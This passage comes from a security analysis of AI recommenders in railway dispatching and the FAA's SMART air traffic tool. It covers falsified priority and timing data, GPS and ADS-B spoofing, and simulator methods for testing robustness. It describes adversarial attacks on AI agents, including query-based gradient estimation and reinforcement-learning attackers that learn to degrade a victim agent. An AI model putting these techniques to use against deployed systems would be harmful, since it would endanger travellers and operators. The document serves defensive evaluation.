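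Train priorities are harder to check than train positions, because no track sensor measures them. Suppose a program like ADA-PMB multiplies each train's delay by a priority weight. Holding an express would delay it by 3 minutes, and holding a freight train would delay it by 5. With weights of 2 for the express and 1 for the freight train, the weighted delays are 3 × 2 = 6 and 5 × 1 = 5, so the program holds the freight train. If someone lowers the express's weight to 1.5, its weighted delay falls to 4.5 and the program holds the express instead. The change would affect every later decision about that train, and the program would still report its plan as optimal.

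ADA-PMB does not account for rolling stock or crews, partly because the necessary data is unavailable. An attacker therefore can't mislead it by falsifying that data, but a plan that looks excellent may still leave a driver in the wrong town or send a train along a route that its driver isn't qualified to use. Train companies have to catch these problems. A tool like KI Dispo, which helps to manage resources, would need this data and would therefore be more exposed to falsification.

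Computing time limits the area ADA-PMB can cover, so DB InfraGO runs several copies side by side. Each copy sends the next one its planned times for trains about to enter that copy's area. In Zieger and Richta's example, one copy plans for a fast train to overtake a slow one. If the copy for the next area doesn't receive this change, it plans for the old order and makes an oncoming train wait too long. False entry times could cause the same mistake. Because the copies finish calculating at different times, even correct changes may need several runs to settle, and a correction to false data would presumably need several too.

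DB InfraGO has also combined more of its dispatching data. In the same magazine issue as Richta's article, Sindl and Schnick report that a new group of systems called EDIS replaced the separate regional ones at the end of June 2025, giving the company a single view of its network for the first time. This should reduce contradictions between regions, but it may also allow one compromised source to mislead more control rooms. That risk depends on how well DB InfraGO has separated the parts of EDIS, which the article does not describe.

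SBB is moving in a similar direction. Its staff control traffic with Iltis, a Siemens system more than 30 years old. Railway PRO's *SBB is preparing a new generation of digital train control systems* reports that the replacement, due from the early 2030s, will connect directly to digital signalling and the timetable planning platform.

### Stopping trains by creating doubt

Railway signalling is fail-safe, meaning that a fault should leave trains in the safer state. If a detector fails and the system can't tell whether a section of track is empty, it treats the section as occupied and holds the next train. An attacker can therefore disrupt traffic by triggering the safety system, without having to defeat it.

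In August 2023, people without authorisation broadcast the emergency "radio-stop" signal on Polish railway radio, halting about 20 trains in the north-west of the country in one evening. More stops followed elsewhere over the next few days. The attack did not involve an AI system. Trains brake automatically when they receive the signal, and the analogue radio system had no way to check who had sent it. The Polish track company, PKP PLK, reported disruption but no danger to passengers, and traffic resumed within hours.

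Adding authentication to an emergency stop signal is not simple. A train driver who sees a car on the line needs every nearby train to stop at once, and a check that wrongly rejected the warning could kill people. The designers accepted false stops so that the system would never miss a real warning.

A weakness in American equipment could have more serious effects. A device at the rear of a train exchanges radio messages with another in the locomotive. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) that weak authentication could let an attacker send brake commands to the rear device, which might stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. Brake failure would be worse than delay, so the fail-safe rule does not cover every consequence of this flaw. CISA gives the flaw a severity score of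 7.2 out of 10 and rates the attack's complexity as low.

According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. The flaw is in a shared radio protocol, so a manufacturer can't fix it by changing only its own product. A Siemens bulletin refers operators to new equipment and protocols that the Association of American Railroads is pursuing. CISA's advisory describes a vulnerability rather than an attack, and the vulnerability doesn't involve AI.

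The largest published cost estimate also rests on cautious operating rules. The British government commissioned KPMG's *The economic impact of a systemic cyber incident to the rail network* (2025), which imagines the loss of the national train communications system for a week. Lines using Level 2 of the European Train Control System, which sends drivers their instructions by radio, stop immediately. Elsewhere, trains may run at up to 100 miles per hour for four hours, then at no more than 60. KPMG puts the total cost at about £1.8 billion:

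| Cost | £ million |
|---|---|
| Direct cost to Network Rail, which runs the tracks | 123.5 |
| Longer journeys for passengers | 281.3 |
| Lost working days | 116.7 |
| Lost production from freight disruption | 520.1 |
| Effects further along supply chains | 760.1 |

The last two rows make up about 71 per cent of the total. They are also the least certain, because KPMG assumed that a shortage of materials reduces output in proportion. KPMG acknowledges that firms could replace some of the missing supplies, which would lower the cost. The scenario is a "reasonable worst case", not a forecast, and KPMG considers a systemic incident of this kind unlikely within two years.

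KPMG's scenario doesn't include an AI system, so £1.8 billion is a poor guide to the cost of an attack on a recommender. If ADA-PMB failed for a week, signals and radios would still work, and dispatchers would go back to planning without it. But the scenario shows how a recommender could make a wider incident worse. A 30-mile stretch takes 18 minutes at 100 mph and 30 minutes at 60 mph. If nobody entered the new 60 mph limit, a recommender would expect each fast train 12 minutes too early and plan overtaking and platforms around the wrong times.

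A recommender with correct data could help dispatchers recover from false stops. Researchers can test this in Flatland without inventing false messages, because a simulated breakdown halts a train much as a false stop command would. They would need to let an adversary choose where and when the breakdowns happen, since 20 trains halted around one junction would disrupt traffic more than 20 halted at random locations.

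An operator could also make the recommender fail-safe by switching it off whenever its data looked suspicious. That would protect dispatchers from some false advice, but an attacker could then disable the tool during a disruption by making its data look suspicious. Even without an automatic switch, a few absurd recommendations might lead dispatchers to stop using the tool. Richta observes that people often expect too much of an AI tool at first and then lose all trust in it after a single error.

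### Attacks on surrounding IT

Most reported cyberattacks on railways have hit ordinary computer systems. In February 2026, a distributed denial-of-service attack flooded Deutsche Bahn's servers with traffic. The Slovak news agency SITA reported that ticket sales and timetable information failed on the company's website and app on a Tuesday. Most services returned that evening, but there were more failures the next morning. Deutsche Bahn declined to speculate about who was responsible, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Neither report mentions an AI system or any effect on dispatching.

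British railways have had similar incidents, though none of the accounts cited here mentions AI. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, an entry in the national risk register, records that the train company Northern shut down its new ticket machines in 2021 after a suspected ransomware attack. In 2024, passengers who logged on to Wi-Fi at some Network Rail stations saw messages about terrorism. ITPro's *Hacking groups have the transport network firmly in their sights* (2026) reports that the attackers probably got in through Telent, the contractor managing the service. The train company LNER also lost control of files held by a supplier.

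ITPro also reports that Network Rail blocked 7.1 million malicious emails between December 2025 and March 2026. That total is a poor measure of the danger to train control, because nearly all of the emails were spam or were rejected by filters on arrival, and only 1,412 carried malware. An attack on Transport for London is more instructive. All 28,000 employees had to visit an office to reset their passwords, and losses and recovery costs reached a reported £29 million. A railway that suspected someone had stolen its dispatchers' passwords might also have to reset them in person while trying to keep trains running.

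No attack on a railway AI recommender appears to be on public record as of December 2026, but this is weak evidence that the tools are secure. Few railways use them, most of the tools in use only give advice, and an attacker who wants publicity gets more of it by taking down a ticket website. A subtle attack might also go unnoticed, because false data that made an assistant recommend the slightly worse of two plans several times a day would add only a few late trains to a network where trains are often late.

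## Where air traffic recommenders are exposed

The FAA extended an AI recommender to the whole United States in November 2026 while it was still validating the tool. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) helps staff plan the flow of traffic. The FAA keeps it separate from the systems that controllers use to keep aircraft apart, so an attack on it should mostly cause delays. But SMART runs in the cloud and takes in data from many organisations, which gives an attacker many possible entry points.

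### What SMART recommends and who reviews it

SMART predicts congestion and suggests other routes, departure times or arrival times, preferably while the aircraft are still on the ground. It was built by Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company with a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) presents SMART as an enhancement to a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will compare expected traffic with capacity for the national command centre. FMDS is still in development, so SMART is running before the system that should eventually supply its data is ready.

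The FAA planned modest first tasks for the tool, starting with rescheduling flights that bad weather had cancelled, Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. At the launch on 21 September, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford also mentioned weather advisories for the command centre and small changes to flight paths, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

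Several people see a recommendation before it affects a flight. FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and forward suggestions to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to act (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). According to early FAA results in the same article, SMART helped to reroute 180 flights between its launch around Washington and its expansion to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

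That is fewer than four flights a day out of more than 44,000 nationwide, too few to reveal much about SMART's advice in rare conditions, let alone under attack. The FAA doesn't appear to have published how much the savings varied or how it estimated what those flights would have done otherwise.

Advice can also reach a flight through its airline. Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA was validating SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports his example of a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. He argued that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around the storm. An attacker could cause similar diversions by delaying a weather feed, since planners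 would again be working from an old picture of the storm.

The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the software is for traffic managers and that "the machine never makes a decision." He compared it to a chess aid that looks four or five moves ahead. A manager can reject the software's advice but may find it hard to check by eye, because its benefit depends on forecasts of flights that haven't taken off yet.

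### Questions from Congress and the controllers' union

On 9 October, within weeks of SMART's launch, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend it. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that they wanted to see safety evaluations, including how the system would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage. They also asked what standards it had to meet before it was used beyond Washington, and who would be responsible if its advice contributed to an accident.

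Twenty-three House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, on 13 October to investigate the FAA's AI-based air traffic tools. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists their questions about the FAA's risk assessments, its plans to test and certify the software, and whether the agency had measurable standards for safety and reliability.

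The FAA had planned to validate SMART for 90 days but expanded it nationwide after 50. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats sent a letter asking what data justified the expansion. They also asked what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, and raised reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the FAA declined to comment on the letter and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

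At the December hearing, a congressman asked Bedford what benchmarks would show whether SMART was ready to expand. Bedford named none, replying that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and kept the tool separate from controllers' systems. That separation limits the harm bad advice can do, but it doesn't show that the advice is good.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association neither endorsed nor opposed SMART when it launched. Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) quotes the union as saying it had no part in the system's design, testing or implementation, and so could not comment on the effect on controllers. The union's lack of involvement also matters for security, because staff who haven't learned what normal advice looks like are less likely to notice when it changes.

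As reported, the lawmakers' questions dealt more with outages, training and inaccurate advice than with deliberate falsification. Even a good answer about outages would not cover attacks, because staff know to plan without SMART when it goes down, but they have no signal to stop using it when it is working normally on false data.

### What is public about SMART's security

Before a US federal agency uses an information system, a senior official must authorise it by reviewing its security controls and accepting the remaining risk. No public document appears to give the date or conditions of SMART's authorisation, or the security level that the FAA assigned to it. Agencies often keep these details confidential, so the FAA may well have completed the process, but outsiders can't tell which attacks the reviewers considered.

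Most of the public detail comes from companies with a commercial interest. According to a blog post by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Air Space Intelligence encrypts data in storage and in transit, limits what each account can do, and requires administrators to log in with more than a password. The post mentions government security approvals only for the version that defence customers use. The encryption and access controls are sensible measures against stolen data and accounts, but they would do little against a false value from a legitimate feed, such as a wrong departure time, because encryption does not check whether data is correct.

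Software updates are another exposed point. Air Space Intelligence's *Resilient Infrastructure* advertises automated pipelines that deliver new features quickly to Flyways, its product for airlines. Fast updates help a supplier close security holes, but an intruder who took over the pipeline could send an altered program to every customer. Fast updates also complicate validation, since the version staff tested in September may not be the one they use in December. It is not public whether SMART shares this pipeline.

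The FAA says SMART does not send information directly into the air traffic control system, and for that reason ruled it out as a cause of the nationwide ground stop on 13 November. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) traces the stop to a contractor's work on a communications line. If so, an intruder in SMART could corrupt its advice but would have no direct connection through which to change a controller's screen.

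The Transportation Department's inspector general examined 45 FAA systems whose failure could have severe effects and found that the agency had not put all the required baseline controls in place. FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the FAA blamed funding, technical limits and operational complexity, and promised to carry out the recommendations by the end of 2026. The audit ended in January, before SMART entered use, so it gives some idea of the older FAA systems around SMART but did not assess SMART itself.

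In July 2026, GAO found that the FAA's process for authorising systems matched all the key practices GAO had identified. But the FAA had fully met only three of the seven objectives for defending its networks, according to Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight*. The unfinished work included monitoring and control over privileged users, both of which would matter if someone with a valid account tampered with a recommender or its data.

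It is also not publicly known what all of SMART's data streams are, which of them are authenticated, what kinds of model the software contains, or whether anyone has tested it with deliberately false data. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it "dumb AI", while some lawmakers worry that it could "hallucinate" safety-critical information. Without a description of the models, nobody outside the project can settle that disagreement or judge whether hidden instructions in a text notice could affect SMART's advice.

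### Which data an attacker could falsify

SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. Its connections are not public, so the table covers the main kinds of data that air traffic tools generally use.

| Data | Can the receiver verify who sent it? | What could expose a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Primary radar, which detects echoes from aircraft | There is no message to verify | Other radars, replies from aircraft |
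| Secondary radar, which asks aircraft for identity and altitude | No | The radar's own measurement of distance and direction |
| ADS-B, in which aircraft broadcast their positions | No | Radar, or the signal's arrival time at several receivers |
| Satellite navigation | Usually not, on civil aircraft | Onboard motion sensors, ground radio beacons |
| Flight plans | Depends on the network and account | The flight's actual departure and path |
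| Weather | Depends on the feed | Other forecasts, weather radar, pilots' reports |
| Airline schedules | Depends on the airline's account | Flight plans, airport records |
| Controller staffing | Depends on the FAA's internal systems | A call to the facility |

The two hundred streams are not all independent, because Air Space Intelligence's commercial product takes much of its information from System Wide Information Management, the FAA's service for distributing air traffic data. If an airline's account sent a false departure time, the same error could appear in the flight plan, the demand forecast for a sector and the expected load at the destination. A program that compared the three would then find no discrepancy.

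Independent physical measurements are better witnesses. An aircraft using ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) works out its position, usually from satellites, and broadcasts it by radio without encryption or a digital signature. Someone with a suitable transmitter could broadcast a "ghost" aircraft that doesn't exist. Ground stations can check the claim by comparing when the signal reaches each of them. For stations at distances $d_A$ and $d_B$ from the aircraft, the difference in arrival time should be

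$$\Delta t = \frac{d_B - d_A}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the message puts the aircraft 30 kilometres from station A and 60 from station B, it should reach A 100 microseconds before B. If it reaches both at once, the transmitter must be equally far from both stations, so the reported position is false.

The same check works on a real aircraft that is broadcasting the wrong position after receiving false satellite signals. Comparing it with its neighbours may not work, because one attack can shift the reported positions of many nearby aircraft, which may still look consistent with one another. The drones in Zongo and colleagues' experiment had this weakness.

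No sensor can check a staffing figure or an airline's intention to delay a flight, just as none can check a train's priority. Someone who wanted to mislead a planning tool might therefore enter false data through an office account rather than transmit false radio signals.

### What satellite interference has done to flights

The two main forms of interference are jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so a receiver usually loses its position and the crew notice. For a recommender, this mostly means missing data. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, and the receiver may keep showing a plausible but wrong position, which gives the recommender wrong data.

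Interference is common in some regions. Countries around the Baltic Sea told the United Nations' aviation agency that it had affected nearly 123,000 flights there in the first four months of 2025. Arizona Daily Star's *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links* notes that Estonia and Finland blame Russia for jamming in the region, which Moscow denies. The figure measures how often interference happens, not how much harm it does, because most airliners can navigate by other means.

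False satellite signals can also disrupt the flow of traffic. In 2022, such signals around Dallas confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). Pilots had to use ground-based navigation and radar guidance, older systems that kept flights moving, but more slowly. A flow tool without data on the interference would have kept planning for normal capacity.

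Smaller aircraft may have fewer backups when they lose GPS. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico, killing both pilots and two flight nurses, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The crew had reported losing GPS and asked controllers for headings, and three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* notes that investigators have not determined a probable cause, so jamming has not yet been shown to have caused the crash.

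The FAA has no defined way to detect all such interference as it happens. GAO reports that monitoring tools exist but that FAA officials cited budget constraints, so the agency investigates after someone complains. The FAA had also not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO reviewed. Without live detection, it can't reliably warn staff who run a recommender that position data from some area has become unsafe to use.

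Text messages to aircraft have a related weakness. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that limited authentication and encryption leave them open to interception and forgery. An attacker could, for example, delay a flight's departure by sending a fake cancellation of its clearance. Other false messages could make a flight unsafe. Even if a recommender gives good advice and managers accept it, the crew could still receive a different instruction. The Transportation Department agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations, which include stronger authentication for these messages.

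### Delay and collision risk

Small errors in an aircraft's reported position are mainly a danger to separation. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers a nautical mile in eight seconds, so a one-mile error changes a flow tool's estimate of when the aircraft will reach a busy sector by about eight seconds, which hardly matters. The same error could remove a fifth of the distance between two aircraft that a controller is keeping five miles apart, a common minimum away from airports. To disrupt the flow, an attacker would need large position errors, which radar should expose, or false values for something else, such as weather or capacity.

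Suppose an airport can land 36 aircraft an hour, and 36 are due in each of the next three hours. Because of a false forecast of low cloud, staff accept only 24 an hour until all 108 have landed, which takes four and a half hours instead of three. The queue grows by 12 aircraft an hour to a peak of 36, then shrinks to nothing over the last hour and a half. The total delay is ½ × 4.5 × 36 = 81 hours, or 45 minutes per flight. If most of the aircraft wait at their departure airports, the danger is no greater than usual, but passengers miss connections and crews run out of permitted working hours.

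An attack that hides a real overload is more dangerous than one that invents a false overload. For example, a team of controllers might be able to handle 40 flights an hour when 46 are on their way. If false departure times make eight of those flights seem to arrive later, the tool predicts 38 and recommends no change. The controllers then receive 15 per cent more traffic than they can comfortably handle. They can slow aircraft down or refuse to accept more from neighbouring sectors, and collision warnings still work, so the risk of aircraft coming too close is indirect. But that risk rises when controllers are overloaded, and keeping SMART separate from their systems does not remove it entirely.

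Researchers have mostly tested tools that keep aircraft apart, such as the learned policy in Zongo and colleagues' drone experiment. Those tests are a poor guide to how SMART would respond, because a flow tool works hours ahead, advises people and can revise its advice when new data arrives. Corrupting a quarter of all position reports might barely affect it, but one false capacity figure could delay dozens of flights. No published experiment appears to attack a nationwide flow tool like SMART. A useful experiment would falsify weather, departure times and capacity, and measure both overloaded sectors and minutes of delay.

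### When a shared supplier fails

In September 2025, a cyberattack hit software that airlines use to share check-in desks and boarding gates, made by the American company Collins Aerospace. The attack began on a Friday night, and by Saturday passengers at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin were queuing while staff checked them in by hand. The European Union's cybersecurity agency confirmed on Monday that the cause was ransomware. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of Monday's departures because Collins had not yet delivered a secure version of the software.

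The attack reduced air traffic even though it didn't target air traffic control or an AI system, because an aircraft can't leave on time if its passengers are stuck at check-in. Any flow tool that relied on published schedules would also have predicted traffic incorrectly. If ten flights that should enter a sector at 10:00 leave 90 minutes late, the tool might delay other flights to make room at 10:00, and the sector might then have too many aircraft at 11:30. To prevent this, airports would have had to report new departure times promptly while their staff were writing boarding passes by hand.

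Airports in several countries failed at the same time because they depended on the same supplier. Air Space Intelligence could create a similar dependence, since AWS lists United, Delta and Alaska among the company's airline customers. Normally, an airline dispatcher and an FAA traffic manager can catch each other's mistakes. If both use tools from one company, an altered component or a corrupted weather feed could give both the same bad advice. How much code and data SMART shares with the airline product is not public.

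Ordinary security failures remain a likely way into air traffic recommenders. Organisations across US aviation reported 352 cyber incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in 2025, up from 151 in 2024 but below the 562 reported in 2022. These counts depend heavily on who reports what, so they don't establish a trend. The weaknesses involved, as listed by Biometric Update, include unpatched software, default passwords and poorly separated networks, all of which attackers can exploit without knowing anything about machine learning.

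SMART works alongside the FAA's existing tools, MeriTalk reports, so for now the agency could lose it and still plan with those tools. When FMDS replaces the old Traffic Flow Management System, the same supplier will provide both the recommender and the underlying traffic management system. An attack that today would remove only an extra source of advice could then also remove the view of traffic that staff need to plan without the recommender.

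## How robustness and resilience are measured in a simulator

To measure how well a recommender performs with bad data, researchers run the same simulated scenario twice, giving the recommender correct data the first time and altered data the second, and compare the results. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents for Real-time Congestion Management* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) presents the fullest method that AI4REALNET has published and tests it on a simulated power grid. The scores are therefore weak evidence about transport, but researchers could use most of the measures for railways or air traffic.

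A power grid is congested when a line is carrying more electricity than it safely can. A learned agent can relieve congestion, for instance by switching connections so that power takes another path. A bad choice can overload other lines until the grid fails, which ends the simulated episode.

### Three perturbation agents

Tjhay and colleagues used three perturbation agents, which altered only the tested agent's inputs and left the grid, the model and its training data unchanged.

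The first imitates random faults. It has no goal, so it shows how the agent copes with noisy sensors and garbled messages, but not with a deliberate attack.

The second looks for harmful changes by estimating gradients. An attacker without the model's weights can do this by nudging one input up and down and watching what happens. If $f(x)$ is the model's score for an action, $x_i$ is one of its inputs and $h$ is a small nudge, the usual estimate is

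$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ means that only input $i$ moves. Take the earlier example of two trains at a junction. Adding a second to train A's reported delay lowers its score by 0.002, and removing a second raises it by 0.002, so the estimate is −0.002 per second. The attacker now knows which way to push and roughly how far. This takes two queries per input, or 400 queries for a model with 200 inputs, so the attacker needs either a copy of the model or a lot of undisturbed access to it.

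The third perturbation agent is trained with reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of such an attacker, the reward is the negative of the victim's, so the attacker gains whatever the victim loses. Over many training episodes, it can learn that a change that is harmless now will lead to a much worse situation an hour later. A gradient estimated for a single decision does not contain this information. However, this attacker must first be trained against the real agent or a good imitation of it.

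Other grid tests disturb the grid itself. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), for example, includes an opponent that repeatedly disconnects a power line chosen at random from a set list, waiting a while between attacks. The agent in that test has correct information about a damaged grid, whereas the agent in the tests by Tjhay and colleagues has false information about a grid that may be undamaged. The railway equivalents are a broken-down train and a false report of one, and a dispatching tool that handles the first well could still fail on the second.

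### The 10 per cent limit

Tjhay and colleagues let the perturbation agents change an input by no more than 10 per cent. A line carrying 200 megawatts could appear to carry anything between 180 and 220. Without some limit, the attacker could report absurd values, and the test would mostly measure whether the system had a plausibility check. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), another grid experiment, uses a perturbation size of 0.1 and similarly explains that the changes should challenge the agent without creating unrealistic states.

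In their drone experiment, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues limited position errors to 60 metres, based on measurements of satellite navigation in cities. They also limited false speeds to 2 metres per second and false headings to 5 degrees. Such limits are easier to defend than a convenient but somewhat arbitrary round number, because each corresponds to how receivers really behave. However, they describe natural errors, and a spoofer could exceed them.

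A percentage limit would work badly for railway data. If the limit applies to the current value, a punctual train's delay of zero cannot be changed, while a 40-minute delay could be changed to anything from 36 to 44 minutes. The attack in the two-train example added 25 seconds to the delay of a train that was on time. A 10 per cent limit would have excluded it, even though it is about the simplest attack available to someone with access to the feed. A percentage limit also makes no sense for whether a track is open or closed. Anyone who applies this method to a railway has to choose a separate limit for each kind of data, and those choices will largely determine the score.

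### Measures of robustness

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, takes its definition of robustness from an international standard: the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no finite test can establish. It notes that AI researchers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean that a model's output stays the same for a stated set of changes to a given input. They distinguish this from generalisation, which is good performance on new data that nobody has tampered with.

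Tjhay and colleagues measure robustness by lost reward, changed actions, survival time and reward per action. Suppose an undisturbed episode lasts $T$ steps and earns reward $r_t$ at step $t$, while the disturbed episode lasts $T'$ steps and earns $r'_t$. The measures can then take this form:

| Measure | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reward | $1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T'} r'_t \big/ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$ | The share of the normal total that the disturbance cost |
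| Changed actions | $\frac{1}{T'} \sum_{t=1}^{T'} \mathbf{1}[a(\nu(s_t)) \neq a(s_t)]$ | How often false data led to a different action from the one that true data would have produced |
| Survival time | $T' / T$ | How much of the normal running time passed before the system failed |
| Reward per action | $\frac{1}{T'} \sum_{t=1}^{T'} r'_t$ | How good the average decision was while the system was still running |

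As before, $s_t$ is the true state and $\nu(s_t)$ is the falsified one. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last row assumes one action per step, and doing nothing counts as an action.

Two attacks can reduce total reward by the same amount but affect the agent differently. Suppose a normal episode earns 1 point a step for 1,000 steps. Under one attack, the agent earns 0.9 points a step but the grid blacks out after 300 steps, for a total of 270. Under another, the grid runs for all 1,000 steps but the agent earns only 0.27 points a step, which also totals 270. Both agents score 27 per cent of the normal reward, although the first made decent decisions until the blackout and the second made poor decisions throughout. Measuring survival time and reward per action distinguishes the two cases.

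The share of changed actions is harder to interpret. Choices between nearly equal options often matter least, so an agent could change half its actions with almost no loss in performance, but changing even one action in a thousand could make the grid fail. The measure is most useful for finding decisions to examine more closely.

The ratios also work only if rewards are positive. Railway researchers often use penalties, such as −1 for each minute of delay. If a normal episode scores −100 and a disturbed one −150, the disturbed episode has earned 150 per cent of the normal reward, and the formula in the table gives a loss of −50 per cent, which would wrongly mean that the attack had improved performance. This is easy to fix by comparing minutes of delay directly or rescaling the rewards first, but without that step a score carried over from grids to railways would be meaningless.

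### Measures of resilience

For resilience, Tjhay and colleagues compare the two reward curves over time. They measure the area between the curves, how long performance declines, and how long it takes to recover. If the decline starts at $t_0$, reaches its worst point at $t_1$ and ends with full recovery at $t_2$, the area is

$$A = \int_{t_0}^{t_2} \left[ r(t) - r'(t) \right] dt$$

The time to decline is $t_1 - t_0$, and the time to recover is $t_2 - t_1$.

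A small railway example shows how these fit together. Suppose false data causes a dispatching tool to hold up trains that would otherwise have kept moving:

| Minutes since the disruption began | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains held up | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

If the number changes steadily between readings, the average over the first ten minutes is 2 trains, which adds 20 train-minutes. The next four intervals add 70, 80, 40 and 10, for a total area of 220 train-minutes. Performance declined for 20 minutes and took another 30 to recover.

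The recovery time depends on what counts as recovered. An operator who considered two delayed trains normal for a busy morning would count recovery as complete at 40 minutes and report a recovery time of 20 minutes instead of 30. The area would hardly change, because the last ten minutes contribute only 10 of the 220 train-minutes. The area is therefore usually the more stable measure, though a short, severe disruption and a long, mild one can have the same area.

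The time to decline should be reported with the depth of the fall, because the time alone doesn't show how well the system coped. A long decline gives staff time to notice that something is wrong and switch the tool off, but it might also mean that the attack stayed hidden for longer. A short decline could come from a sudden collapse or from a small dip that the agent corrected at once.

### What happened on the grid

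Tjhay and colleagues ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps each on a simulated power grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* uses five-minute steps on a 14-bus grid, with episodes of the same length. At that step size, 8,064 steps cover 28 days.

In most tests with random faults or estimated gradients, the agent kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and survival time. Under the learned attacker, the three measures scored relative to normal performance all fell below 30 per cent. If an undisturbed episode lasts the full 28 days, a survival score of 30 per cent means the grid failed after just over eight days.

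The gap between those results is the study's most useful finding. A team that had tested only random faults, or even the gradient attack, would have had good reason to call this agent robust. The results differed because the tester got better at finding the same agent's weak points. A robustness score therefore partly measures how hard the tester tried to break the system, and it is close to meaningless without a description of the attacker.

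An average above 90 per cent can also include some disasters. If average survival across 35 episodes is about 91 per cent, every episode could have ended slightly early, or 32 could have run to the end while three failed almost immediately. The difference would matter a great deal to grid operators and railways.

Recovery times need more caution than robustness scores, because a grid that has failed doesn't recover within the episode. For example, two agents might each face ten disturbances. The first recovers from eight in 30 minutes and from two in 90, so it averages 42 minutes. The second also recovers from eight in 30 minutes, but the grid collapses in the other two. If only completed recoveries are counted, the second agent averages 30 minutes and looks more resilient, although it is worse.

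Early failure can also distort the area between the curves. An episode that ends on day 3 accumulates losses for only three days, so its total may be smaller than that of an agent that struggled on for four weeks. The tester can partly correct this by counting the reward after a failure as zero until the planned end of the episode. For recovery times, the tester can follow medical researchers, who record "at least this long" for patients who leave a trial early instead of dropping them. Because a grid collapse is a serious failure and not just missing data, the tester should report the number of collapses next to the average whichever method is used.

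This matters most for the learned attacker, because the agent survived for the shortest time against it. A short average decline or recovery in those tests is weak evidence of resilience, because it could come from early disturbances that the agent happened to get through before the one that ended the episode.

Different measures can also rank attacks differently. The voltage-control experiment compared a quick attack, which makes one calculation and pushes most readings to the limit, with a slower one that improves its changes over several rounds. The quick attack reduced the agent's reward more on average, but the slower one caused substantially more voltage violations. An operator worried mainly about voltage would therefore misjudge which attack is worse if they ranked the two by reward.

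### From the grid to Flatland and BlueSky

AI4REALNET has since extended the approach to its other two networks. Its evaluation protocol, deliverable D4.1, has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. According to CORDIS, the protocol includes perturbation agents specific to each domain and measures resilience by recovery after a disturbance. The project also upgraded Flatland and BlueSky with new scenarios and indicators. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* also lists scalability, safety and the balance between AI and human as things to assess.

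According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, two validation campaigns will produce all the results. The project runs until the end of March 2027, and as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published results from its perturbation agents in either transport simulator. The public summaries also omit the details that would matter most to a security specialist, such as which railway or flight data the agents may alter and by how much.

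Some of the grid measures need a new meaning in transport. A grid episode ends with a blackout, but a badly dispatched railway keeps running badly. The closest thing to a blackout in Flatland is a deadlock, in which trains block one another and cannot move for the rest of the episode. A plausible translation looks like this:

| On the grid | On a railway | In air traffic flow |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Time until the first deadlock | Time until a sector receives more flights than its controllers can handle |
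| Lost reward | Extra minutes of delay, missed connections | Extra minutes of delay, extra fuel |
| Changed actions | A different train order or route | A different slot, route or sector split |
| Time to recover | Time until delays return to the undisturbed level | The same, plus time until no sector is overloaded |

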